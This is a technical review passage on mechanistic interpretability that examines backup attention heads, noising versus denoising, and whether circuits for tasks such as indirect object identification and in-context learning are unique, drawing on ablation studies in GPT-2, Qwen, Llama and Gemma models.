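Noising and denoising a component give different results when its effect depends on the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the difference is itself an interaction:

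noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

This interaction is between the component and all the routes that bypass it. It is negative when the component matters less because those routes also carry the clean signal, as would happen if they were redundant with it.

In GPT-2 small, denoising name mover 9.9 raised the margin by 2.575, but noising it lowered the margin by only 0.294. An interaction of −2.281 accounts for the difference, so noising showed only a small part of the head's effect. For the same reason, noising ranked the four backups that most resemble name movers between 15th and 128th of the 144 heads, while denoising ranked them between 4th and 12th.

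Denoising can therefore reveal these heads without a primary set, but it misses others. The duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads had denoising effects close to zero because of the AND-gate problem: their signals are useful only when other heads also have clean inputs. All nine of these heads ranked in the top 26 by noising, but only one did by denoising.

The rank correlation between noising and denoising depends on the corrupted prompt. In GPT-2 small, it was 0.51 when the corrupted prompts used three unrelated names and 0.92 when they only swapped the two names. In GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15 with unrelated names.

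A negative interaction doesn't show what a head is a backup for. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked how the documented backups' noising effects changed after they ablated the name movers. Three of the four heads that resemble name movers, 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, had almost the same effect as before. Head 10.2's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, even though its interaction with the rest of the model as a whole was small. Head 11.2 went from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. So the eight heads that Wang and colleagues grouped as backups don't all respond to the loss of the name movers in the same way.

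Interactions can also reverse the effect of ablating a whole group of heads. Ablating the 118 heads outside the 26-head circuit lowered the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. Ablating all 144 heads therefore lowered the margin less than ablating only the 26.

### Correcting the gradients

Attribution patching is a fast approximation to activation patching. It multiplies the change in each component's activation between the clean and corrupted prompts by the gradient of the output, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every component. If a later layer compensates for a component, the component's direct and indirect effects have opposite signs and may nearly cancel, leaving it with a score close to zero even though it matters.

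In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) address this cancellation with a correction called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute scores. If one layer causes the cancellation, blocking its gradient exposes the component's effect. In their experiments, GradDrop either reduced the number of important components that the method missed or left that number unchanged.

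Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, modify the gradients in three ways and leave the model's forward computation unchanged:

- They calculate the attention gradients as if attention were spread more evenly over the text. Attention weights always add up to 1, so reducing one raises the others, which can offset the loss.
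- They treat the scale of the normalisation step as fixed, which removes the effect of rescaling.
- They halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals, such as an attention weight and the value it applies to.

These corrections help recover the effects of active components whose loss is compensated for downstream, but they are less useful for backups. In the proof by Gong and colleagues, the backup has a zero gradient along its only path to the output, so blocking other paths cannot expose it. On the documented backups, GradDrop improved the ROC-AUC of attribution patching only from 0.650 to 0.665. Subtracting the GradDrop scores in the intact model from those in the damaged model raised it to 0.938, almost as high as conditional co-ablation's.

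### Ablating groups of components

If several components share a function, ablating them together should do more damage than you would expect from ablating each one alone. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found this in ten small transformers trained to sort numbers, each with 16 heads and four MLP layers. Ye looked for components with large gradients but little effect when ablated alone. Ablating one of them reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating all of them together reduced it by 43.8 points.

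The factor of 14 overstates the redundancy, because it compares the joint loss with the average single loss instead of the sum. Ye classified an average of 3.5 heads per model as components of this kind, not counting MLP layers. If the joint ablation covered only these heads, their single losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss was about four times that. The models varied widely. In one, single knockouts lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and the joint ablation lowered it by 14. In another, single knockouts slightly improved accuracy, but the joint ablation reduced it from 73% to zero.

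Ye attributes the result to components that compensate for one another. Components whose separate contributions simply add together could produce a similar pattern, because accuracy counted only perfectly sorted sequences, and small losses of margin may not change any answers until several add up. The joint ablation in GPT-2 small doesn't have this ambiguity, since Gong and colleagues measured the margin itself.

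Choosing which components to group is harder in larger models. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) grouped heads that focus their attention on the same inputs, then compared ablating each group with ablating random groups of the same size. In two models with about a billion parameters, the groups mattered more than random ones. In a third model, which routes each token through a few of its specialised subnetworks, ablating the group improved the predictions. Heads that are active together are therefore only candidates for a shared function until ablating them together confirms it.

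The choice of score affects the conclusion. Ablating one group of components lowered the right token's logit by 52.5 standard deviations more than the average for random groups, but it raised prediction error by only 1.95 standard deviations more than the average. Xu suggests that later components partly reconstructed the missing output. However, prediction error depends on differences between logits, so it would also change little if the ablation lowered most tokens' logits by similar amounts.

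### Searching again after deleting the first circuit

Another approach is to delete a circuit and repeat the search that found it to check for a replacement. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, did this for a behaviour that depends on the difference between people and things. A model should favour a person after "The victim was examined by the" and an inanimate cause after "The victim was blinded by the".

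Their search ranked edges by gradient and kept the smallest circuit that restored at least 85% of the difference between the two prompts. They found such circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. After they deleted each circuit's edges, the best circuit in the remaining edges restored less than 0.05% of the difference in every model. When they deleted only the 20 highest-ranked edges, the best replacement restored 1.6% to 5.6%.

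This is evidence against a compact backup that is separate from the original circuit. Punzo and colleagues note that it doesn't rule out redundancy spread over many more edges or backups that would appear with other data or another search objective.

The test can also miss a backup that shares an early step with the original circuit. In the name task, the name movers and their backups both rely on earlier heads to detect the repeated name. Deleting the whole circuit would cut off the backups' inputs too, so the search would find no replacement, even though the backups work when only the name movers are deleted. The animacy circuits may have a similar bottleneck, because the connection from the input to the first MLP layer was among the most important in the models.

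### What a search for backups must assume

Conditional co-ablation avoids this problem by removing only the primary set, but the analyst must know which set to remove. In principle, a search could try every set. In GPT-2 small, trying every group of three heads as the primary set would require ablating all 17 million groups of four, which would take about four days on one GPU at the speed Gong and colleagues report. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, the same search would take about 250 years. Both searches would still miss any backup that responds only when more than three heads fail. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that exact searches over all combinations are intractable for current models.

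The score ranks components but doesn't determine how many are backups, so the analyst must also choose a cutoff. Gong and colleagues took the top eight heads in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had already listed eight, and the top ten in the other models. Adding the selected heads to S and repeating the procedure could reveal further backups, as in the example where A, B and C can each do the whole task. Even if a later round finds nothing, backups that cover for one another may remain, because removing any one of them would have no effect.

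## How many different sets of parts are each enough on their own?

Deleting a circuit and searching for a replacement can miss an alternative that shares an early step with the deleted circuit. Another approach is to leave the model whole and search for a second circuit that reuses as little of the first as possible. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for the name task and several others in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. (They are not the team that studied AND, OR and ADDER gates.) They were testing the common assumption that each behaviour has only one mechanism, or nearly so. Hanna and colleagues (2024) held a version of this assumption, expecting a circuit that is both faithful and complete to be relatively unique.

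### Edge sets that work with everything else at zero

The search builds on DiscoGP, a method from Yu, Niu and colleagues' *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (2024). They set everything outside the circuit to zero because, they argued, replacing a component's output with an average, or with its value on another prompt, leaves some information about the input in the model. Under this test, circuits from earlier studies often performed little better than chance.

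Chen and colleagues call a set of edges a "sheaf" if it can perform the task when all other edges are set to zero. Setting edges to zero also removes any constant signals that later components rely on, so a sheaf may need edges that supply those signals as well as edges that carry the names.

DiscoGP can prune individual weights as well as edges, but Chen and colleagues use it only to select edges and leave the weights unchanged. The method gives each edge e an adjustable number lₑ. A function σ converts this number into a value between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly the search favours keeping the edge. The search then adjusts all the numbers to reduce three penalties:

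- The fidelity penalty is high when the kept edges don't reproduce the full model's answer.
- The sparsity penalty is the average of σ(lₑ) over all edges.
- The completeness penalty is high when the rest of the model, without the kept edges, still favours one of the possible answers.

Chen and colleagues add a fourth penalty for overlap with a set R from an earlier run:

overlap penalty = (sum of σ(lₑ) over the edges in R) / (total number of edges)

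Keeping an edge from R therefore adds a larger penalty than keeping a new one. The search will still reuse an edge from R if losing it would harm the other objectives by more than that penalty.

### Two sets that share 96 edges

For the name task in GPT-2 small, this search produced two edge sets that both work alone.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
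| Accuracy with only this set | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without this set | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The sets share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges in their union. Without the overlap penalty, two runs with different random starting values shared 18.5%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the actual overlap is about twice what chance would produce, although Chen and colleagues describe 4.1% as close to chance.

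Accuracy here is the share of prompts on which the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one. This is a more lenient test than preserving a share of the margin, because a set with a margin of 0.1 on every prompt would have 100% accuracy but preserve only about 3% of GPT-2 small's usual margin of 3.56.

The two sets also look much more alike if we compare their nodes, the components that the edges connect. Set A uses 68% of the nodes in the model's graph, set B uses 73%, and the nodes they share make up 64% of the nodes used by either set. For random selections of the same sizes, that figure would be about 54%. The sets therefore differ mainly in which edges they use.

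Chen and colleagues found similar pairs for eight other tests, most of them about grammatical agreement and one about completing a Python function's documentation. The overlap ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%, and every set had an accuracy above 91%.

### What do 20 sets have in common?

Chen and colleagues then ran the search for the name task 20 times with the overlap penalty and 20 times without it. With the penalty, the sets averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy.

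| Number of sets | Edges in all sets, no penalty | Edges in any set, no penalty | Edges in all sets, with penalty | Edges in any set, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 292 | 1,576 | 213 | 1,654 |
| 5 | 64 | 3,089 | 41 | 3,399 |
| 10 | 32 | 4,752 | 25 | 4,856 |
| 15 | 28 | 5,760 | 13 | 6,504 |
| 20 | 20 | 6,560 | 11 | 7,382 |

Adding more sets can only shrink their intersection and grow their union, so these trends are expected, and a comparison with random sets is more useful. Twenty random sets of 929 edges would cover about 14,300 edges and almost certainly have none in common. The actual sets cover about half as many, and the last five runs with the penalty all kept the same 11 shared edges.

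When Chen and colleagues kept only the 11 shared edges and set all others to zero, accuracy was still above 90%. If 90% accuracy counts as sufficient, none of the 20 sets is minimal, because each contains the same 11 edges, which are sufficient on their own. At a 99% threshold, the other edges may be needed, and the 20 sets may contain different minimal sufficient sets. The experiment shows that many different edge sets are sufficient, but not how many minimal sufficient sets there are.

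ACDC, the greedy pruning method, also gave varying circuits when Chen and colleagues kept the threshold fixed but changed the order of heads within each layer. When they replaced activations with those from another prompt, the circuits averaged 353 edges, 174 of which appeared in every run. When they replaced activations with zeros, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, 302 of which appeared in every run. How unique a circuit appears therefore depends on the replacement value as well as the search.

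### The three-edge set

Starting from the 11 shared edges, Chen and colleagues searched exhaustively for the smallest subset that preserved performance. They found a set of three edges with 86.7% accuracy:

1. From the input to the first MLP layer (MLP 0).
2. From MLP 0 to the value input of head 10.7, which determines what the head writes but not where it attends.
3. From head 10.7 to the output.

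The three edges form a single chain, so the set needs all of them when it runs alone. But removing any one of them from the full model makes almost no difference.

| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 99.8% |
| 1 and 2 | 31.3% |
| 1 and 3 | 31.4% |
| 2 and 3 | 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

None of the three edges is necessary on its own, but any two form a breaking set. If adding edges never hurt, every sufficient set would have to contain at least two of the three, by the hitting-set relation.

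The chain alone can't explain these results, because removing one edge already disconnects it. With edge 3 removed, head 10.7 can affect the output only through the MLP in its own layer and the components in the last layer. Removing edge 2 as well changes only what the head sends to those components, yet accuracy falls from 99.8% to 31.6%. This drop is surprisingly large and would be worth replicating.

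Chen and colleagues also searched for sets without any of the three edges. For the full name task, no such set exceeded 80% accuracy. They succeeded only after searching separately on prompts where the right name comes first and prompts where it comes second. Each search found a set with high accuracy and less than 3.5% of the model's edges. They conclude that the three edges seem indispensable only when the two kinds of prompt are treated as one task.

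But splitting the prompts may also make the task easier. If the right name always comes first, a circuit can succeed by choosing the first name, without detecting which name is repeated. This shortcut would fail on half of the mixed prompts. The sets without the three edges are therefore weak evidence that the full task doesn't require those edges.

### Why does the rest of the model fail?

Sets A and B each have perfect accuracy alone. The model without A has an accuracy of only 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though it still contains 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges.

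One possible reason is that the 96 shared edges are essential. Suppose a task needs edge c and at least one of edges a and b. The sets {a, c} and {b, c} are then both sufficient. Removing {a, c} leaves only b, so the task fails, but a isn't necessary, since {b, c} works without it. The failure shows that {a, c} is a breaking set, and removing c alone would also break the task. In GPT-2 small, the shared edges could play the role of c. All 20 sets in the larger experiment share edges whose removal breaks the full model, although Chen and colleagues don't say whether A and B share them too.

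The other possible explanation is interference. B works when about 31,200 other edges are off, but most of those edges are on in the model without A, and some may push the output toward the wrong name. By the hitting-set relation, interference would be the only explanation if A and B shared no edges. Restoring only the 96 shared edges to this model would help separate the two explanations. Accuracy should recover if the model fails because those edges are missing, but it may not if the cause is interference.

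The search also makes this failure more likely. The completeness penalty pushes the rest of the model towards equal probabilities for the possible answers, so an accuracy near 50% is partly a result of the penalty and isn't independent evidence that the kept edges include everything the model uses. Yu and colleagues introduced the penalty to ensure that the search had found all the parts specific to the task, but in the example with a, b and c, the search can satisfy the penalty with {a, c} and leave out b.

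Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion is stricter because it requires the circuit and the full model to still match after losing the same parts. The set {a, c} fails this test because losing a breaks the circuit but not the full model. Only {a, b, c} is complete. Chen and colleagues show that circuits that work alone and whose removal breaks the model are far from unique. Circuits that meet the stricter criterion could still be nearly unique, which would be close to the uniqueness expected in 2024.

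### Could the search create a route that the model doesn't use?

A mask search can choose any combination of about 32,500 edges, so it might find one that produces the right answer when everything else is off, even though the intact model gets the answer another way. Chen and colleagues argue that their sets, unlike backup heads, are already active in normal operation. But a sheaf test runs each set alone, so it can't show how much the set contributes to the answer in the intact model.

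The three-edge set may be an example of such an artificial route. If Chen and colleagues number heads from zero, as Wang and colleagues do, head 10.7 is one of the two negative heads. In the intact model, it attends to "Mary" and lowers her logit. The three-edge set has no edge into the inputs that determine where the head attends, so the head should attend equally to every word so far. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so a head that suppresses the names it attends to would lower John's logit more, and the model would choose Mary. This explanation is an inference from the wiring and the head's known behaviour, but it fits the high accuracy of such a small set.

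Another experiment suggests that the lenient scoring contributes to the variety of circuits. Chen and colleagues ran EdgePruning on the name task with two objectives. One rewarded circuits for choosing the right name, and the other for matching the full model's probabilities for every token.

| | Choose the right name | Match all probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of edges | 320 | 499 |
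| Accuracy | 98.7% | 97.0% |
| Lowest overlap between two circuits | 6.4% | 34.0% |
| Edges shared by all circuits | 35 | 226 |
| Edges in at least one circuit | 644 | 787 |

The circuits were much more alike when they had to match the whole output. Chen and colleagues attribute this to edges that help preserve the output in general but have little to do with the task. It is equally plausible that the stricter objective rules out shortcuts that choose the right name but otherwise behave differently from the model. Two circuits could still differ in about two-thirds of their combined edges, so the scoring doesn't explain all of the variation.

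### Does the number of possible sets guarantee several good ones?

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that different edge sets should often produce the same answers. They assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the output, whichever other edges are present, and they ignore the normalisation layers, so the effect of a set is the sum of the effects of its edges.

Suppose that we describe each set's effect by D numbers, such as its effect on one score for each of D prompts. If no edge changes any of these numbers by more than B, a set of s edges can change each of them by at most sB in either direction. We can divide this range into cells of width δ, giving at most

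K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ

cells in total, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If there are more than K possible sets of s edges, at least two must fall into the same cell and so have effects within δ of each other. A further condition, which requires many more sets per cell, guarantees that two such sets overlap little.

For the last step, suppose the full model's top logit always exceeds every other logit by a margin of at least γ. Changing each logit by less than γ/2 then can't change the model's answer. So two sets whose logits each differ from the full model's by less than γ/2 must give the same answers.

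The counting step shows only that two sets have similar outputs, so both could give the same wrong answers. The proof therefore assumes that the pruned model's output also stays close to the full model's. The main theorem also assumes that two matching sets with little overlap exist.

The counting condition is also hard to meet, because K grows exponentially with D. The proof simplifies the graph to one edge per head or MLP layer, or 156 edges for GPT-2 small, which allows at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ sets of any one size. Even with only ten cells for each number, cells outnumber sets once D exceeds 45. With the experiment's 32,500 edges and sets of 1,000, the limit on D is about 1,900.

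The assumption that effects add up is also doubtful for the circuits themselves. In the three-edge chain, for example, no edge can affect the answer without the other two. The argument therefore makes many alternatives plausible but doesn't prove that GPT-2 small has them.

### Small groups of neurons that change an answer

Testing every subset of a small group of components shows how many are sufficient, which a search over thousands of edges can't do. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tests all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 MLP neurons.

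The main experiment used questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. Yavuz copied the activations of selected neurons from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and measured whether the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar". For each question and model, Yavuz chose the 12 neurons from those with the largest measured or estimated effects.

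| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which all 12 neurons flip the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flips the Lion King answer | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Smallest flipping subset, range over questions | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Flipped questions with two disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. Flipping it rarely took the full group, and in many cases two subsets with no neuron in common could each do it. Yavuz identified these disjoint subsets by their effect on the margin and didn't check whether the model would generate the intermediate answer. For the Lion King question, the four-neuron subsets of Qwen3-1.7B that passed that check all contained the same two neurons.

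Disjoint flipping subsets were more common when the model was less confident, appearing in 13 of 15 cases with an original margin below 4 and in 4 of 13 cases with a margin of at least 4. Yavuz describes this link as exploratory because the cutoff of 4 was chosen after looking at some of the data and the questions also differed in other ways.

The link is also to be expected because the neurons' effects were roughly additive, though their combined effect was usually somewhat less than the sum of their separate effects. When the margin is small, fewer neurons are needed to flip the answer, which leaves more for a second subset. Disjoint subsets can therefore arise when an effect is spread over many neurons, even if no neuron acts as a backup for another.

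Flipping an answer does not show that a subset can perform the task alone, because the rest of the model stays on and the copied activations bring in information from another question. Patching the 12 neurons typically lowered the original answer's logit by 3.7 and raised the intermediate answer's by 4.1. A flipping subset is therefore more like a breaking set for the original answer than a sufficient set, though it also promotes a particular replacement.

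Two disjoint sufficient sets would be evidence of redundancy, but a model with no redundancy can still have disjoint breaking sets. In the toy model where all three components are required, each component is a breaking set by itself, so there are three disjoint breaking sets but only one sufficient set.

In an earlier experiment, Yavuz found that the choice of replacement value can determine whether there are any sufficient subsets to count. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin between the options by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. If a subset is considered sufficient when it produces at least half of the selected group's effect, each question had between 15 and 306 minimal sufficient subsets, and eight of the ten questions had at least two that shared no neurons.

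But when Yavuz replaced the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so they probably supplied a constant signal rather than information about a particular city. This replacement therefore leaves almost no effect to divide among subsets of the group. The same problem could affect sheaves, since zeroing the other edges also removes constant signals.

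### From tiny networks to Gemma-9B

In very small networks, researchers can check every possible circuit. According to Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for small MLPs trained on Boolean functions such as AND and OR. Many networks had several circuits that each made no errors. A single circuit could also have more than one valid interpretation, and several algorithms could match the same network. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

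This is stronger evidence of non-uniqueness than repeated searches can provide, because the differences can't come from a search that stopped at an imperfect answer. But the tasks were simple and the networks were much smaller than a language model, so the result doesn't show how many alternatives a language model has.

Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, looked for minimum sufficient sets of attention heads in Gemma-9B on three tasks: recognising grammatical sentences, checking sums and checking answers to word problems. Their definition requires redundancy within a set H, because restoring any K heads from H to a model without H must recover at least a share ε of the lost performance. They used K = 10 and ε = 0.25.

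This is a much weaker requirement than the keep-only test, because all the heads outside H stay on. The pass mark is also low. For checking sums, performance was 0.99 in the full model and 0.55 after the search removed the heads in the most important quarter of the layers, so recovering the required quarter of the difference takes a score of only 0.66. The score comes from a simple classifier trained on the model's final activations, so it measures whether those activations distinguish right sums from wrong ones, not whether the model gives the right answer.

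Taken literally, the definition also lets any ten heads qualify, because restoring all ten gives back the full model. The search returns a more informative set because it starts with all the heads in the important layers and removes groups that perform poorly. But it tests only ten random groups at each step, so it can't confirm that every group of ten would pass.

The selected heads varied across 20 runs. Chowdhary and colleagues suggest that each task may have several equivalent circuits. The variation could also come from the random sampling, and comparing only the heads selected in each run can't distinguish between these explanations.

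### Can different circuits share one mechanism?

Makou and colleagues interpret the variation between circuits differently than Chen and colleagues do, arguing that two circuits may contain different edges but perform the same computation, so a count of distinct circuits isn't a count of distinct mechanisms.

They studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Given a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model should continue with "D". They divided the tokens into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a mixed condition. They ran ACDC three times for each condition and model, giving 75 circuits. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they didn't penalise overlap, and they replaced removed edges with activations from another prompt instead of zeros.

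The circuits varied considerably. In the largest model, pairs of circuits from the same frequency band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined edges, and pairs from different bands shared 36.6%. But a circuit from one run worked almost equally well on data from another run in the same band, where its accuracy averaged between 99.0% and 101.7% of the original.

Makou and colleagues tested whether the differences between bands mattered by starting with the edges shared by all five conditions and adding the edges found in only one band. In the largest model, the added edges improved results on other bands 97% as much as on the band where they were found. Edges that seemed specific to rare words, for example, were almost as useful for common ones.

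They also exchanged activations between prompts from different bands. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the transferred activations at least 94% of the time. This suggests that these models represent the word to be copied in a similar way whether it is common or rare.

The strict intersection of the circuits was a poor guide to this shared computation. In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions had only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model except the smallest. The intersection loses an edge if one condition's circuit uses a different but equivalent one, even though all the circuits perform the same step.

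Makou and colleagues checked whether their methods could detect different mechanisms where they exist. They trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised pair, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that copying and recall used different components in six of these models, and in those six the circuits differed in both structure and function.

These results don't rule out different mechanisms for the name task. The copying circuits came from separate searches with no pressure to differ, whereas the overlap penalty pushes the search toward unusual alternatives. The three-edge set may be one of these alternatives, since it appears to produce the name by a method that the intact model doesn't use. A more direct test would be to exchange activations between sets A and B while each runs alone. If B still produced the right name with activations from A,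 the two sets would probably perform the same computation through different connections.

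## If no single part matters, does the behaviour need few parts or many?

As in the earlier toy models, single knockouts can have almost no effect either because components have spare copies or because many components each add a little. The number of components the behaviour needs is very different in the two cases. If the pass mark is 80% of the margin, the behaviour needs 80 heads when a hundred heads each supply 1%, but only one when a single head supplies the whole margin and has a full backup.

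### Tests that separate copies from sums

| Experiment | Few components with spare copies | Many small contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the joint loss with the sum of the single losses | Joint loss is much larger | The two are about equal |
| Plot the damage against the number removed | No damage, then a sudden fall | Steady decline |
| Keep a few and ablate the rest | The behaviour survives | Only their share survives |
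| Amplify those few | Unnecessary | Replaces the rest, if all carry the same signal |

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the joint effect of removing components superadditive if it exceeds the sum of their single effects and subadditive if it falls short. Spare copies produce superadditive effects, while components in a chain produce subadditive ones. For example, if head A passes a signal to head B, removing either one loses the whole signal, so the two single losses add up to twice the joint loss.

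In the earlier toy model, ten components contribute 10% each, so the damage plot is a straight line. If any one of the ten could do the whole job, the line would stay at 100% for nine removals and drop to zero at the tenth. The plot should show the margin rather than accuracy, because accuracy can make components that each contribute a share look like components that could each do the whole job. Ye's 14-fold joint effect in sorting networks is ambiguous for this reason.

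Chen and colleagues ran a small joint test on the edges they had sorted into AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2 small. They removed one or two random edges into the same component, 30 times for each receiving component, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. For ADDER gates, removing two edges did much more damage than removing one. For AND gates, the second removal added little. Removing one edge of an OR gate had little effect, but the sorting partly guaranteed this, because it classed an edge as OR only if noising had not selected it.

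Another useful check is to freeze later components at their normal outputs, as Gong and colleagues did. This should greatly increase the measured effect of a component that has a backup, but barely change the effect of one that just adds its own share. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this for the name task in GPT-2 small, averaging over random choices of which later components to freeze. Under ordinary noising, the name movers scored 0.14 and their backups 0.74. With later components frozen, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60, the order expected from their roles in the intact model.

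### Readers and brakes in in-context learning

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies a behaviour in which knocking out any single component has almost no effect. The main prompts contain twelve short sentences, each followed by one of two arbitrary labels. For instance, "foo" might follow pleasant sentences and "bar" might follow complaints. The model has to label a thirteenth sentence, the query.

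In this account, heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the residual stream at that sentence's label. At the end of the prompt, about 90 heads in the upper layers, called readers, attend to the labels of sentences in the same class as the query and copy those labels. Copier heads in the last six layers turn the result into logits. About two dozen brakes work against the most recent label in the prompt.

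Gao and Gao replaced heads' outputs with their averages and measured the margin in nats, the natural-log units also used for logits. They chose the sets of readers and brakes using one sample of prompts and tested them on another.

| Change in margin (nats) | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Most harmful single knockout | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Most helpful single knockout | +0.13 | +0.12 |
| 20 readers removed | −0.74 | −0.56 |
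| 20 random heads removed | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| 24 brakes removed | +1.39 | +1.90 |
| 24 random heads removed | +0.22 | +0.12 |

The head whose disruption worsened the result by 0.14 nats in Qwen3-4B helps to compute the class of the query. Disrupting any single reader worsened it by only 0.09 nats at most. In Llama, Gao and Gao tested 288 upper-layer heads, and 271 of them changed the margin by no more than 0.03 nats in either direction.

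The intact Qwen3-4B had an average margin of 0.68 nats, which makes the right label about twice as probable as the wrong one. Removing the 20 readers therefore erased roughly the whole margin, and removing the brakes nearly tripled it.

Without the brakes, however, the model is biased toward whichever label came last, because the readers attend more to recent labels. Averaging over prompts with the examples in many orders hides this bias. The model therefore doesn't need the brakes to achieve a high average margin, but it needs them as a group if the behaviour to explain includes treating early and late examples alike.

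### Do the effects add up?

The joint loss of 0.74 nats should be compared with the sum of the single losses over all 20 readers, rather than with a single loss of 0.09. If the single losses averaged 0.037 nats, they would add up to the joint loss without any redundancy. In Llama, the average would need to be 0.028. The readers' results are therefore compatible with a plain sum, although these averages are calculated from the joint effects, not from measured single effects.

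Llama's brakes are harder to explain this way. Only 17 of the 288 heads had effects above 0.03 nats in size, and at least one of those was a reader. The brakes' individual effects would sum to at most 2.16 nats, which assumes that the other 16 heads were all brakes with the maximum effect of 0.12 and that the remaining eight brakes each had an effect of 0.03. The actual sum is probably well below the joint effect of 1.90. The brakes may partly compensate for one another, as the two negative heads in GPT-2 small do.

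Gao and Gao report a direct comparison for layers 22 and 23 of Qwen3-4B. For rare-word labels such as "zorp", removing heads in these layers together worsened performance by 0.36 nats, while the effects of removing them one at a time added up to a drop of only 0.01. The harmful single removals alone added up to 0.32, close to the joint drop, but removing other heads improved performance and brought the total near zero. Removing those heads no longer helped once the rest were gone, as would be expected if they act as brakes on the others. A superadditive effect can therefore come from brakes, without any redundancy.

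In the first 20 layers, the effects of removing heads come closer to simply adding up. Of the 640 heads in these layers, 636 changed the margin by 0.02 nats or less when removed individually. Gao and Gao also removed heads in five groups of four layers, one group at a time. The resulting drops in the margin add up to 0.27 nats for rare-word labels and 0.16 for symbols such as "foo". Removing all the heads in these layers that had no assigned role lowered the margin by 0.29 and 0.16 nats. The two experiments didn't cover exactly the same heads, but their agreement makes large interactions between the groups unlikely.

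The losses from removing heads one at a time can also add up to more than the whole margin. In another set of prompts, some of which used ordinary words as labels, 89 heads in Qwen3-4B each lowered the margin when removed alone. Their losses added up to 4.69 nats, about twice the average margin. This may be partly because some of the 89 heads pass the signal to one another, so the sum counts the same signal more than once. A count or total based on single effects can therefore overestimate the size of the mechanism as well as underestimate it.

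### The gain bound

Gao and Gao argue that the model uses many heads because each can write only a little. They show that a head's direct contribution to the margin is at most

m × ‖WΔv‖ × ‖w‖ / ρ

where m is the head's attention to the relevant labels, Δv is the difference between the two labels' stored values, and W is the matrix that converts what the head reads into what it writes. The direction w separates the right label from the wrong one in the logits, and ρ is the scale of the final residual stream. If no head can contribute more than β and the heads' direct contributions supply a margin M, at least M/β heads must contribute, rounded up.

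No head in Qwen3-4B directly contributed more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so a margin of 0.68 nats needs at least four heads. Gao and Gao give a minimum of seven for a margin of 1.3 nats, but 1.33 nats was the change in margin when they replaced the query with a sentence of the other class. A single head can account for up to 0.4 nats of that change by going from adding 0.2 to subtracting 0.2, and they give the minimum for this case as four. In practice, 14 heads supplied half of the change and 46 supplied 80%.

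The bound doesn't fully explain why there are so many readers. It covers direct contributions, but the readers work mostly through later components. Attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66 nats of the intact margin, and attention in the main reader layers contributed 0.14. In principle, one reader could steer all the copiers. Also, 0.2 nats is the most that any head wrote in the intact model. A head that attended more strongly to the right labels might write more.

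As a partial test, Gao and Gao removed the seven heads in the last six layers that had the largest direct contributions. They predicted a loss of 0.3 to 0.5 nats and measured a loss of 0.16 nats, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.56 to a gain of 0.24. They count this as weak support.

The bound does explain why a model with capped reader outputs needs many readers for a large margin. Gao and Gao built a small model with such a cap, setting its weights by hand. Its margin grew almost in proportion to the number of readers, from 0.16 nats with one to 0.49 with three, 1.25 with eight and 2.53 with twenty. They also trained a small model, with 3.4 million parameters, to do the task, and it needed only one or two readers for a margin near 10 nats. The lookup can therefore run on very few heads, and the large number in Qwen3-4B comes from how that model carries it out.

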